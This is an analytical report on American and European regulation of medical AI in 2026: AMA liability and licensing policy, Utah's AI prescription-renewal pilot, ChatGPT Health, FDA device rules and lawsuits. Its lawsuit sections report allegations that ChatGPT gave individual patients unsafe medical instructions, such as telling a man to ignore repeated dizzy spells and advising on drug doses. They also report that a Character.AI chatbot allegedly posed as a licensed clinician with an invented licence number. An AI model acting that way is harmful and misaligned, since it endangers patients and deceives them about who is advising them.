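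One delegate, Avani Patel, repeated a colleague's story to show why a doctor should check an AI program's conclusions. The program had read a laboratory value of 11.2 as HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes. The value was actually the patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. An HbA1c of 11.2% would mean badly controlled diabetes, while a haemoglobin of 11.2 is at most mild anaemia. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), which reproduces a news report of the debate, doesn't identify the program. The story is second-hand, but it shows the kind of mistake that a doctor who knows the patient would probably catch.

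Delegates also wanted doctors to see the evidence behind a recommendation. If software suggests a heart drug, the doctor should be able to tell whether it is supported by a large trial or only by expert opinion. The AMA will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for attributing and grading evidence, according to *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026). Critics of HealthBench made a similar complaint about its criteria. This is one of the AMA's more achievable requests, because a lab could meet it without giving up any control of its model.

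The audits would mainly apply to health insurers. An insurer that uses AI in refusing to pay for treatment would have to give the doctor and patient the clinical reasoning, the sources and the tool's version history. Auditors would check the tool at least once a year, and again after any material change to the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines. Labs release new models every few months, so an insurer that kept up with them could face several audits a year. The AMA also opposes replacing physicians' review of coverage decisions with autonomous AI.

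### The autumn frameworks

On 1 October 2026 the AMA and five specialty organisations issued a joint statement on the role of augmented intelligence in healthcare. ACP's *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026) lists the other signatories as the national bodies for family doctors, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, internists, and surgeons. The family doctors' academy had asked in June for further study instead of a resolution, so its signature shows some common ground by autumn. All six organisations adopted the AMA's term "augmented intelligence" in the statement, which is better evidence of the AMA's influence within medicine than of any influence on the AI labs.

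Less than two weeks later, the AMA published a framework for agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Bruce (2026) summarised the position in the title *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. Under that wording, software could do more as the evidence improves. The same month, the AMA proposed risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI in medicine.

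The AMA followed with a framework on liability on 29 October, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). The AMA divided responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. It also objected to vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). If a hospital has promised to indemnify a software company, the hospital will end up paying any damages a patient wins from the company.

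In November delegates went further on both subjects by adopting a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, which the AMA announced under the headline "Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor". They also called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA wants the law to make AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

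The 2019 policy made developers responsible for failures of autonomous systems. The 2026 shield would also cover tools that a doctor supervises, and it is much less obvious that the doctor should be free of blame when those fail.

### Who can foresee, prevent and insure against an error

The AMA argues first that a developer can foresee errors that a doctor cannot. The company knows what data it trained on and where the model failed in testing, and it may receive complaints from hundreds of hospitals, while a doctor sees one recommendation about one patient. In the AMA's example, the software makes a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to verify what information it used.

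This premise is strong while developers keep that information to themselves. But the AMA also wants them to disclose it, and a doctor who receives a list of a product's known faults has "reason to know" about them. Better disclosure would therefore make patients safer but also return some liability to doctors. The AMA may accept this, but a long warning that nobody has time to read could protect a developer legally without helping a doctor avoid the error.

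Responsibility for preventing harm is harder to assign. A developer can correct a fault for every user at once, whereas a doctor can only catch its effects one patient at a time. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the AMA's view that doctors shouldn't have to prevent harm from clinical AI when so much of its development and use is outside their control. Ehrenfeld told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided", because the developer, vendor or buyer is often better placed to manage the risk.

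Doctors can still prevent some errors. If software suggests ten times the normal dose of a common drug, the prescriber is the last person who can stop it, and can do so without understanding the algorithm. The argument for moving liability to the developer is strongest when no doctor is involved or when a doctor couldn't see the fault.

Insurance is the third part of the case. A company that sells to thousands of clinics can spread the cost of cover among them through its prices. Insurers would presumably charge more for riskier products, which would give the company a reason to improve them. Cover would also let an injured patient collect compensation when the developer is a start-up with little money. Doctors carry insurance too, but raising their premiums does little to make a developer fix its software. However, insurers have few past claims on which to base their prices, so compulsory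 cover might be expensive at first and favour large companies. WHO's experts had a similar worry about regulation.

The AMA would also hold a hospital responsible for harmful errors if it requires its doctors to use a triage system, which ranks patients by urgency, because a doctor who distrusts the system can't simply avoid it. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally agree developers should monitor their products' performance, but they have less reason to welcome this liability. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk.

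Courts may already be moving partly in the AMA's direction. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. But in a wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, a court in Alabama ruled that the developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The AMA also insists that doctors make the final decisions, though for different reasons.

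### A wrong dose with a doctor's signature

The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* addresses who is responsible when an algorithm recommends a prescription that harms a patient. Responsibility depends heavily on what the doctor could have noticed.

An 80-year-old man weighing 80 kg comes to hospital with a blood clot in his leg. The usual treatment dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, is 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, or 160 mg a day for him. His kidneys have recently begun to fail, and the dose for severe kidney disease is 1 mg per kilogram once a day, or 80 mg. The hospital's software uses a kidney test from last year and recommends 160 mg a day. The doctor signs the order, and the man has a serious bleed.

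Under ordinary malpractice law, the patient must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the bleed. If last week's kidney result was in his chart and the doctor didn't look at it, he has a good case, since a competent doctor would check kidney function before prescribing this drug to an 80-year-old man. The software's mistake doesn't excuse the doctor, although the software's maker might share the damages if the product was defective.

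If the software had instead displayed last year's result under yesterday's date, a careful doctor could easily have made the same decision, so the malpractice claim would be much weaker. The man would have to sue the software's maker, or the hospital if it had connected the systems badly. He would probably need technical experts and records that only those organisations hold.

In the second version, the AMA's proposal would protect the doctor and direct the claim at the maker, or possibly at the hospital if it had required doctors to use the software. The doctor already has a good defence in that version, so the proposal would mainly spare them the lawsuit. In the first version, the doctor's protection depends on what lawmakers mean by using a product "as intended". If the instructions require doctors to check recent test results, the doctor is unprotected because they didn't look. If the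 law requires only that the doctor used the software for the right kind of patient, it could excuse them for signing carelessly.

The 2024 principle is a better basis for a law, because it makes liability depend on what the doctor knew or had reason to know. It would leave the first doctor liable and protect the second.

The patient's position also depends on whether legislators adopt the whole package. If they shield doctors from liability but let developers rely on agreements like the one in Alabama, he could have no claim against either. Compulsory insurance would not solve this by itself, since an insurer pays only when its customer is liable. Any shield for doctors should therefore come with a clear right for patients to claim against someone else.

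A general chatbot makes the doctor's position worse. If the doctor had asked ChatGPT for the dose through a $20-a-month personal account, that would have breached OpenAI's terms of use. If the doctor had then paid the man $500,000 and tried to recover it from OpenAI under the contract, the cap would have limited the claim to $240. The man never accepted those terms, so the cap shouldn't limit his own claim against OpenAI, but OpenAI could still argue that the decision was the doctor's.

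### Whether software can hold a licence

In all these versions a doctor signed the order, but Utah is testing what happens when no doctor does. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for companies that test AI products. Since January 2026 it has let Doctronic, a health-technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. At launch, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software worked alone. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the AI.

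Renewing a prescription is often just paperwork. A woman who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for six years mainly needs more tablets. But some of these drugs can raise potassium to dangerous levels or strain the kidneys, and a doctor may use the renewal to order a blood test. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, told AMA delegates in June that renewals for conditions such as diabetes and depression "are not merely administrative transactions". After the meeting, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, argued in *The Salt Lake Tribune* that patients and doctors need to know that someone has rigorously evaluated such systems, and criticised the lack of that assurance.

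Others want to make this kind of prescribing permanent. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2025, would let an AI product qualify as a prescriber if the FDA had authorised it and the state allowed it. The Cicero Institute, a policy group in Texas, has written a model state bill for an autonomous AI provider.

There is a reasonable case for some kind of licence. A board could test the software, restrict it to certain drugs, and suspend it if patients came to harm. Suspending one program would stop every copy in the state, a wider effect than suspending one doctor. The developer would have a strong reason to report problems early if it could lose the licence for hiding them.

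But medical boards designed their licensing system for people. A developer can replace a model overnight, so the model that passed an examination may not be the one in use a month later. Retraining and reprimands are meant for someone with a career to protect. Journal editors had refused to accept chatbots as authors for a similar reason. A permit held by the company, with new tests after each major update, would suit the software better than a physician's licence. The AMA's refusal to call software a physician doesn't rule out such a permit.

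The Federation of State Medical Boards has focused mainly on doctors, whom its member boards can discipline. Under its 2024 policy, a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. This is stricter on doctors than the AMA's shield, and it reflects the boards' job of protecting the public from bad doctors. The policy gives the boards little help with Utah's pilot, where the software can renew a prescription with no doctor to hold responsible. The federation set up a workgroup in May to address this gap.

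Some doctors feared that the federation would enable AI licences. In March 2026 Roxanne Tyroch proposed that the AMA draft model legislation to prevent this. The federation can't license anyone, so such a law would mainly have restricted its advice. In June delegates adopted a more cautious policy, under which the AMA would study licensing and lobby for physicians to direct autonomous tools.

The November decision settled the AMA's position, but state legislatures still decide who may practise medicine. Doctronic's software works under an agreement with Utah, without a physician's licence, so a ban on such licences would not affect the pilot. The pilot would have to stop if Utah enacted the June demand for a treating physician's direction.

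### Doctors' income and patients' access

Critics can fairly suspect the AMA of protecting its members, because an AI that renews prescriptions threatens both doctors' authority and the fees they earn from visits. The association has long campaigned against "scope creep", its name for letting nurses, pharmacists and others do work that doctors consider theirs. Fierce Healthcare reported that in June 2026 delegates also strengthened the AMA's opposition to corporate control of medical practice, adopting what the association called some of its most specific guidance to date.

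Requiring a doctor for every renewal could seriously harm patients. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets on Friday and can't get an appointment for three weeks may stop taking them. Under that requirement, AI can help doctors work faster but can't help where there is no doctor. According to Tyroch's own proposal, AI could help rural doctors provide care more like that available in cities.

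AMA delegates replied that cheap AI could make inequality worse. Leanna Knight, a delegate for doctors in training, warned that poor communities might receive "algorithmic care instead of direct physician evaluation" while other patients continued to see doctors. That could well happen, particularly if insurers or state governments saw AI as a way to avoid paying for clinics. But for some patients the only current alternative to AI is no care, and a rule requiring a doctor wouldn't give them access to one.

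NOHARM offers some evidence for both sides. Even the worst AI system it tested was safer than doing nothing, so an imperfect tool may be much better than none, and the doctors in the study did not always improve on the software. But doctors and software together could have done better than either alone. NOHARM did not test prescription renewals, so Utah's results should be more useful for deciding whether those need a doctor.

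The objection is strongest against the AMA's definition of a qualified human. A pharmacist may be better than a surgeon at spotting a dangerous combination of drugs, but only the surgeon is a physician. OpenAI's usage policy is more sensible on this point because it accepts any appropriately involved licensed professional. The same suspicion applies to the AMA's demand for physician-led teams in every setting, and to its 2019 policy that doctors shouldn't bear the costs of AI without sufficient payment.

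In 2024 a federal rule required doctors and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed new liability for doctors, arguing that they can't inspect the algorithms. That argument has some merit, but a duty to make reasonable efforts already takes this limit into account.

Much of the rest of what the AMA wants would benefit patients, so self-interest is a poor explanation for it. Developers would have to disclose their training data, insurers would have to explain refusals, and companies couldn't use gag clauses to hide injuries. Requiring developers to carry insurance would save doctors money, but it would also protect patients. These measures are worth adopting regardless of the AMA's position on licences.

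### The labs' response

There is no sign that any lab changed its terms because of the AMA. In 2019 the association said developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability in their agreements with users. OpenAI's terms still place the risk on the user and cap what the company pays. Anthropic's usage policy makes the qualified reviewer responsible for a medical recommendation. The labs could answer that they sell general-purpose models, not autonomous clinical systems, but neither company has moved toward the AMA's position in these documents.

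It is too early to expect the labs to have responded to the November vote. Anthropic's current usage policy took effect the same week, and OpenAI had already revised its own in October. If legislators make insurance compulsory, the labs may have to change their contracts, and the AMA could claim some credit. The closest match so far to the AMA's demand is the malpractice cover for Doctronic's AI. A medical company bought that cover, and the product needed Utah's permission to operate.

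## ChatGPT's health-records feature, the lawsuits and the regulators

Doctronic could not renew prescriptions until Utah relaxed its rules. OpenAI did not seek a similar exemption to let ChatGPT read people's medical records, because it presents the feature as a way for users to understand their health, not as a medical device. The FDA has not challenged that description so far, but several people who blame ChatGPT for serious harm are disputing it in court.

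### What OpenAI released in January and July

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI opened a separate health space inside ChatGPT to a small group of early users. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), these users could connect American medical records, Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal, then ask how their cholesterol was changing or what to raise at an appointment. OpenAI described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

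On 23 July, OpenAI released the feature more widely to adults in the United States, including those who don't pay (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT can now read Apple Health data and records from supported hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical and the laboratory-testing company Function Health. By then more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January.

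The privacy terms changed substantially between the two releases. In January OpenAI promised that information in the health space would never flow into a user's other chats. But early users had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. In July OpenAI therefore let the chatbot draw on connected records in any conversation. ChatGPT asks the user's permission each time unless the user chooses to always allow it.

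OpenAI does not use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertisements. It deletes synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects the source, but data already in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. These protections are mostly the company's own promises. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, applies to hospitals, doctors and insurers, and generally stops protecting a record once the patient shares a copy with a consumer app.

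Doctors took part as individuals, as they had in HealthBench, and neither announcement mentions a medical association. Over two years they commented on model answers more than 600,000 times, and OpenAI says they shaped how urgently ChatGPT tells people to see a clinician. Doctors also tested the July version before its release.

OpenAI warns users that a health record connected to ChatGPT may still list a drug they have stopped taking. The AMA worries that doctors will miss outdated entries like this, and with this feature patients have to spot them themselves.

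### How well it recognises an emergency

The Mount Sinai study that found ChatGPT's suicide-crisis message unreliable was mainly a test of triage. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short cases from 21 areas of medicine. Three doctors used guidelines from 56 medical societies to set the correct urgency for each case. The researchers then gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race, gender and access to care, and collected 960 answers.

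In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the doctors had. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction). The cases it underrated included diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acid build up in the blood, and patients whose breathing was about to fail. It also apparently rated only 35% of the non-urgent cases correctly.

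epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that when a case played down the symptoms, the odds of ChatGPT shifting towards less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect.

The 52% figure is alarming, but it is less precise than a figure based on 960 separate cases would be. Each case appears 16 times, so one emergency that the chatbot misjudged every time would add 16 failures. The doctors also wrote the cases to test the chatbot, and a real patient might have given more information in a second message.

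OpenAI's own figures are very different. Ashley Alexander, its vice-president for health products, told reporters in July that the latest GPT-5 models correctly send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoid sending them there unnecessarily 99% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* quotes her. She was describing newer models and OpenAI's own tests, so both results could be accurate. A test made up mostly of obvious emergencies would produce a much higher score than one with many cases of early ketoacidosis.

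Even if ChatGPT were right 99% of the time, it would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose 10 million people ask about a new symptom in a week and 1% of them, or 100,000, have an emergency. At OpenAI's rates, ChatGPT would miss up to 1,000 emergencies and needlessly tell about 99,000 other people to go to hospital. At the Mount Sinai rate, it would miss 52,000 emergencies.

Patients also affect the result by leaving out details. *AI in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes a randomised Oxford study with more than 1,200 participants. People using chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time, no better than people using an ordinary web search. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full details directly, the chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases. Connected records could close part of this gap by supplying a patient's history,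 but patients would still have to describe new symptoms themselves.

### When a health chatbot becomes a medical device

The FDA can assess each function of a product separately, so American law may treat three questions from the same ChatGPT user differently. Suppose a woman of 60 with high blood pressure has connected her health records to ChatGPT. One Saturday she asks it for a walking plan, then what her latest potassium result means, and finally whether a swollen calf and some breathlessness can wait until Monday. Those two symptoms together could mean that a blood clot has travelled to her lungs.

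The FDA starts with a product's intended use. OpenAI's statement that the product isn't for diagnosis helps the company, but FDA rules also allow the agency to consider a product's advertising, its design and the circumstances in which it is sold. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard's health-law centre, argues that a maker's claims about intended use "are not enough to escape regulation". OpenAI has made that argument easier by advertising help with understanding test results. It also publicises how reliably its models recognise emergencies, which seems inconsistent with the product having no diagnostic purpose.

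Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) told the FDA in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that people's everyday reliance on chatbots for emotional support doesn't fit traditional ideas of intended use. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, described a "legal gray zone" in which some makers of mental-health chatbots avoid regulation by calling them wellness products or adding disclaimers.

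Next, the agency would ask whether Congress has excluded the function from the definition of a device. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, which should cover the walking plan. It also excludes software that only stores or displays laboratory results, but not software meant to interpret them for diagnosis or treatment. Explaining what a potassium result means for someone with high blood pressure looks like interpretation. The exclusion for decision support doesn't apply, because the user isn't a health professional.

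The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products that still count as devices. In January 2026 it reissued its guidance on general wellness products along with its guidance on decision support. The wellness guidance applies this policy to low-risk products whose makers promote them only for general health. A wearable that tracks sleep can qualify, but one sold to detect sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, can't.

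An older FDA policy on mobile apps may matter more for the woman's third question. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against apps that use a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT does much the same. But a checklist app has a limited set of answers that someone can inspect in advance, while ChatGPT's answers are open-ended and may change if she asks again.

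If the FDA decided to regulate the function, OpenAI would have to show that the function was reasonably safe and effective for that use. OpenAI would have no close precedent. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

The FDA probably has both a good legal argument for treating parts of the product as a medical device and enough discretion not to regulate it. The product's stated purpose gives the agency a respectable reason not to.

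### The FDA's advisers and its August paper

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI in medical devices in November 2024 and its use in mental health a year later. At the second meeting, the agency asked about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression who didn't want ordinary therapy. According to RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots*, the panel was reluctant to recommend such a product for higher-risk patients, including children, unless a clinician supervised its use, and was also concerned about a version sold without a prescription.

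On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, stresses that the paper contains 26 questions and does not change policy. The agency suggests judging a function on two scales. One is how independently it acts, from offering information through directing someone's actions to acting alone. The other is how much harm a wrong output could do. Explaining what potassium does would rank low on both. Telling the woman to stay at home until Monday would rank higher, because it would direct her action and a mistake could kill her.

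The FDA is also considering a "competency assessment" modelled loosely on a doctor's training, according to Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach*. A product would first take benchmark tests and then have to show that it performs well in clinical use. HealthBench or NOHARM could serve as the benchmark tests, but neither could replace the clinical stage.

Patients may need stronger safeguards than doctors because they are less able to recognise an error, according to the FDA paper described in Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency also raises the possibility of monitoring the general-purpose model on which a device is built. If a start-up built a regulated product on an OpenAI model, the FDA could then monitor OpenAI's updates to that model, even if it never regulated ChatGPT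 itself.

But the FDA's discussion paper doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices, as Covington's *FDA releases highly anticipated discussion paper* (2026) points out. That is the question that matters most to OpenAI, because the scheme for grading devices doesn't apply to a product that falls outside the definition.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European Union law also looks first at the purpose the maker states in its labels, instructions and advertising. Software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, so the company needs a certificate from an independent assessor before selling it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that software that checks a patient's own data for drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device. Software that explains the woman's potassium result would be hard to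 distinguish from this if OpenAI offered the explanation to guide her treatment. The AI Act sets further requirements for AI devices that need an outside certificate.

The United Kingdom also relies on intended purpose, but its rules are based on an older EU directive that puts much medical software in the lowest-risk class. Makers can generally register such software without outside assessment. The government has planned to move more software into higher classes.

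OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from its January test, and released the feature only in the United States in July. European medical device law may be one reason, but Europe's strict rules on health data are at least as likely an explanation. The feature would also need different connections to hospital records there.

### What the AMA and OpenAI want from the FDA

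The FDA accepted comments on its paper until 19 October. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent hundreds. According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, provider groups asked the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

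That month the AMA called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients and support "responsible medical device innovation", which sounds much like what a technology company would say. The AMA differed more clearly from technology companies in its other positions that year, especially in its April letter to Congress, where it argued that disclaimers shouldn't let a chatbot avoid regulatory review.

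OpenAI made its requests in a report on how people use ChatGPT for health. Gizmodo's *More than 40 million people use ChatGPT daily for healthcare advice* quotes OpenAI's appeal for a "clear and workable regulatory policy" that would encourage innovation. The company wanted a clearer route to market for consumer medical devices that use AI. It has also asked for clarity on which low-risk uses need no FDA review. It is unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta has made equally specific requests.

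| Question | AMA | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What should bring a product under review? | What it does, however its maker markets it | It offers ChatGPT as a product not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and wants clearer exemptions for low-risk uses |
| How strict should the rules be? | In proportion to the risk | Clear, workable and favourable to innovation |
| Who should check the evidence? | Outside auditors, for tools that work with some autonomy | It asks the FDA to work with industry on the rules; so far it mostly tests ChatGPT's medical answers itself |
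| What about patients' data? | Limits on what chatbots collect and on advertising | Full access to the world's medical data |
| Who should bear the cost of errors? | Developers, for much of what doctors now bear | Its terms leave most of the risk with the user |

The AMA and OpenAI could both accept a general rule to regulate according to risk, but they would disagree about how to apply it to ChatGPT. The AMA would judge the risk by the advice people receive, while OpenAI would presumably start from its stated purpose for the product.

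The AMA has the better argument on this point, because the woman with the swollen calf faces the same danger whatever OpenAI says in its announcement. A rule based on function needs limits, though, or the FDA would have to review every search engine and medical encyclopaedia. The paper's scales offer a reasonable limit, since they separate general information from directions given to a particular person.

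OpenAI's request for clarity is also fair. A company that wanted to sell a chatbot to the public as a diagnostic tool would currently struggle to find out what evidence the FDA would accept. That uncertainty encourages companies to offer the same answers but describe the product more vaguely.

### A pastor's blood clots

In the week of the July release, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. His case concerns GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT, which he used before the health-records feature existed. The account below is his, taken from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

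Winters had spent years seeking explanations for bowel and pelvic problems when he began asking ChatGPT about them in 2024, at first in general terms. When he asked that October about numbness in his thigh, it listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025 it was interpreting a prostate test, offering to help plan his treatment and recommending supplements. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave disclaimers less often as the exchanges grew longer.

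According to the complaint, ChatGPT then diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. It allegedly advised him to rest in a recliner and not to treat his dizzy spells as serious until he had at least eight to ten more. It later called tenderness in his groin "very likely another minor piece of the long story". Hours after that, on the morning of 13 July 2025, he collapsed with clots in both lungs. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

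ArentFox Schiff reports that Winters makes eight claims. Several come from ordinary product law, which lets an injured person sue over a defective design or a failure to warn. In another, he accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, relying on negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety law can itself establish carelessness. Without that doctrine, he would have to convince a jury of what a careful AI company should have done.

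The licensing claim faces some difficulty because California's legislators had human beings and the businesses that employ them in mind when they barred unlicensed people from diagnosing or treating illness. OpenAI can also rely on the old distinction between general information and advice to a client. If Winters's account is accurate, he can reply persuasively that a plan based on his own test results, symptoms and history is nothing like the general information in a medical book.

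The product liability claims may be stronger. California law holds makers responsible for uses they could reasonably foresee, including some misuse, so the statement that ChatGPT isn't intended for diagnosis would help OpenAI less in court than at the FDA. OpenAI reports hundreds of millions of health users a week, so it would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee people relying on ChatGPT for medical advice. Winters must still show that ChatGPT is legally a product, that its design was defective, and that he would have avoided the clots without its advice.

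OpenAI says its chatbot isn't meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Asked about the case, Alexander told reporters that "treating chatbots as the whole story" behind medical decisions oversimplifies them, and that many people lack timely care. Both points are true of the public at large, but they don't explain why a chatbot would tell a man with repeated dizzy spells to wait for eight more.

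Winters wants damages and a pause in ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it. He also wants the court to make ChatGPT refuse all diagnosis and treatment and automatically end conversations in medical emergencies. Ending those conversations could be dangerous, because someone with chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance and may need persuading.

The court has joined the case with others in a coordinated proceeding called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. It does not appear to have decided whether ChatGPT practised medicine.

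### Other claims of unlicensed practice

The mother of Sam Nelson, a student who died in 2025 after combining Xanax, kratom and alcohol, had made a similar accusation in May. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) quotes her family's claim that ChatGPT "actively recommended" taking Xanax and kratom together. Her suit also seeks to pause ChatGPT Health.

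In October David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law. He had been in hospital with mental-health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He says it helped him choose medicines, advised him on doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The same month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that they allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures.

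These allegations resemble each other more than they resemble the suicide cases. In each, ChatGPT allegedly gave a particular person instructions that a doctor or pharmacist would need a licence to give. They also involve medicines or untreated symptoms, where a court can compare the advice with established practice.

### California's law on posing as a clinician

California's AB 489 took effect on 1 January 2026. It extends the state's existing bans on falsely claiming a healthcare licence to companies that develop or deploy AI. These companies may not use titles, letters or phrases, in advertising or in the product, that suggest a licensed person is providing the care or advice. A company could break the law by putting "Dr" before the name of a chatbot that gives medical advice, or if its chatbot claims to be a nurse. Each prohibited use counts as a separate violation.

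Mia Bonta introduced the bill in the state assembly. The California Medical Association and SEIU California, a union whose members include hospital workers, sponsored it. Both had an interest in keeping software from passing as their members, but patients also benefit, because someone who wrongly believes a nurse has read her message may stop looking for help.

Unusually, the law gives professional licensing boards jurisdiction over violations by AI companies, which hold no licences. California's medical board could, for example, pursue the maker of a chatbot that claimed to be a doctor.

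AB 489 doesn't forbid medical advice from software that is identified as software, so it is a poor fit for the Winters case, whose main complaint is about ChatGPT's advice. Winters does accuse OpenAI of violating California's AI licensing rules, but his injury came almost six months before AB 489 took effect, and courts presume that new laws don't apply to earlier conduct. Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI is closer to the law's purpose. In May 2026 the state alleged that the company's chatbots had posed as licensed medical professionals and, in one instance, invented a licence number.

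### Who changed the product

OpenAI made the most visible change to ChatGPT's health feature, dropping its separate space, because users kept asking about their health outside it. The change removed a privacy protection that OpenAI had advertised six months earlier.

OpenAI says individual doctors influenced ChatGPT's answers. There is much less evidence that medical associations did. The AMA made its proposal to the FDA three months after the wide release, so it can't have affected that release, and the FDA has not yet acted on it. The 56 societies whose guidelines the Mount Sinai doctors used did affect how outsiders judged the product, though they never asked OpenAI for anything.

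The Mount Sinai result may have pushed OpenAI to improve. In its July announcement, the company highlighted "meaningful gains" in recognising when urgent care may be needed. But OpenAI doesn't credit the study, and emergency referrals had been one of HealthBench's themes since 2025.

Medical device law probably influenced how OpenAI described the product more than it influenced the product itself. The phrase "diagnosis or treatment" closely follows the legal definition of a device, and a company unconcerned about the FDA would have had little reason to use it. The FDA influenced this wording without opening a case, but patients gained only the wording, which many of them will never read.

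The courts have not yet changed the feature. OpenAI released it nationwide in the week that Winters asked a judge to stop it. OpenAI would find it much harder to ignore a ruling that ChatGPT practised medicine, or a large award of damages, and the prospect of either may already influence its decisions.

AB 489 is the best example of a medical body getting what it wanted, and it probably explains OpenAI's rule against implying that an AI has credentials. But that rule applies to what other companies build. The rule would not have changed the advice Winters says he received, because his complaint is that ChatGPT behaved like a doctor, whether or not it claimed to be one.

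## Joint standards, and how AI use changed medical advice to patients

By January 2026, when OpenAI first connected ChatGPT to medical records, most American doctors were using some form of AI at work, and many patients were asking chatbots about their health. Medical bodies had to decide what to tell both groups. The AMA began teaching patients how to question a chatbot. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, wrote guidance on AI with a coalition whose members include Google and OpenAI.

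### How many doctors use AI

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of doctors chose at least one AI use from a list of 17, nearly double the 38% who used AI in 2023. The association's announcement, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that use more than doubled, to 81%. That figure includes another 9% who weren't sure which AI uses their practice offered. The association counted only actual use in 2023, so the 38% should be compared with the 72%.

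The survey ran from 15 January to 2 February and covered 1,692 doctors, of whom 1,342 answered this question. Participation was voluntary, so doctors who were already interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. The AMA had also added two uses to its list since 2024 and begun counting some unfinished questionnaires. But these changes could hardly explain a rise of 24 points in two years.

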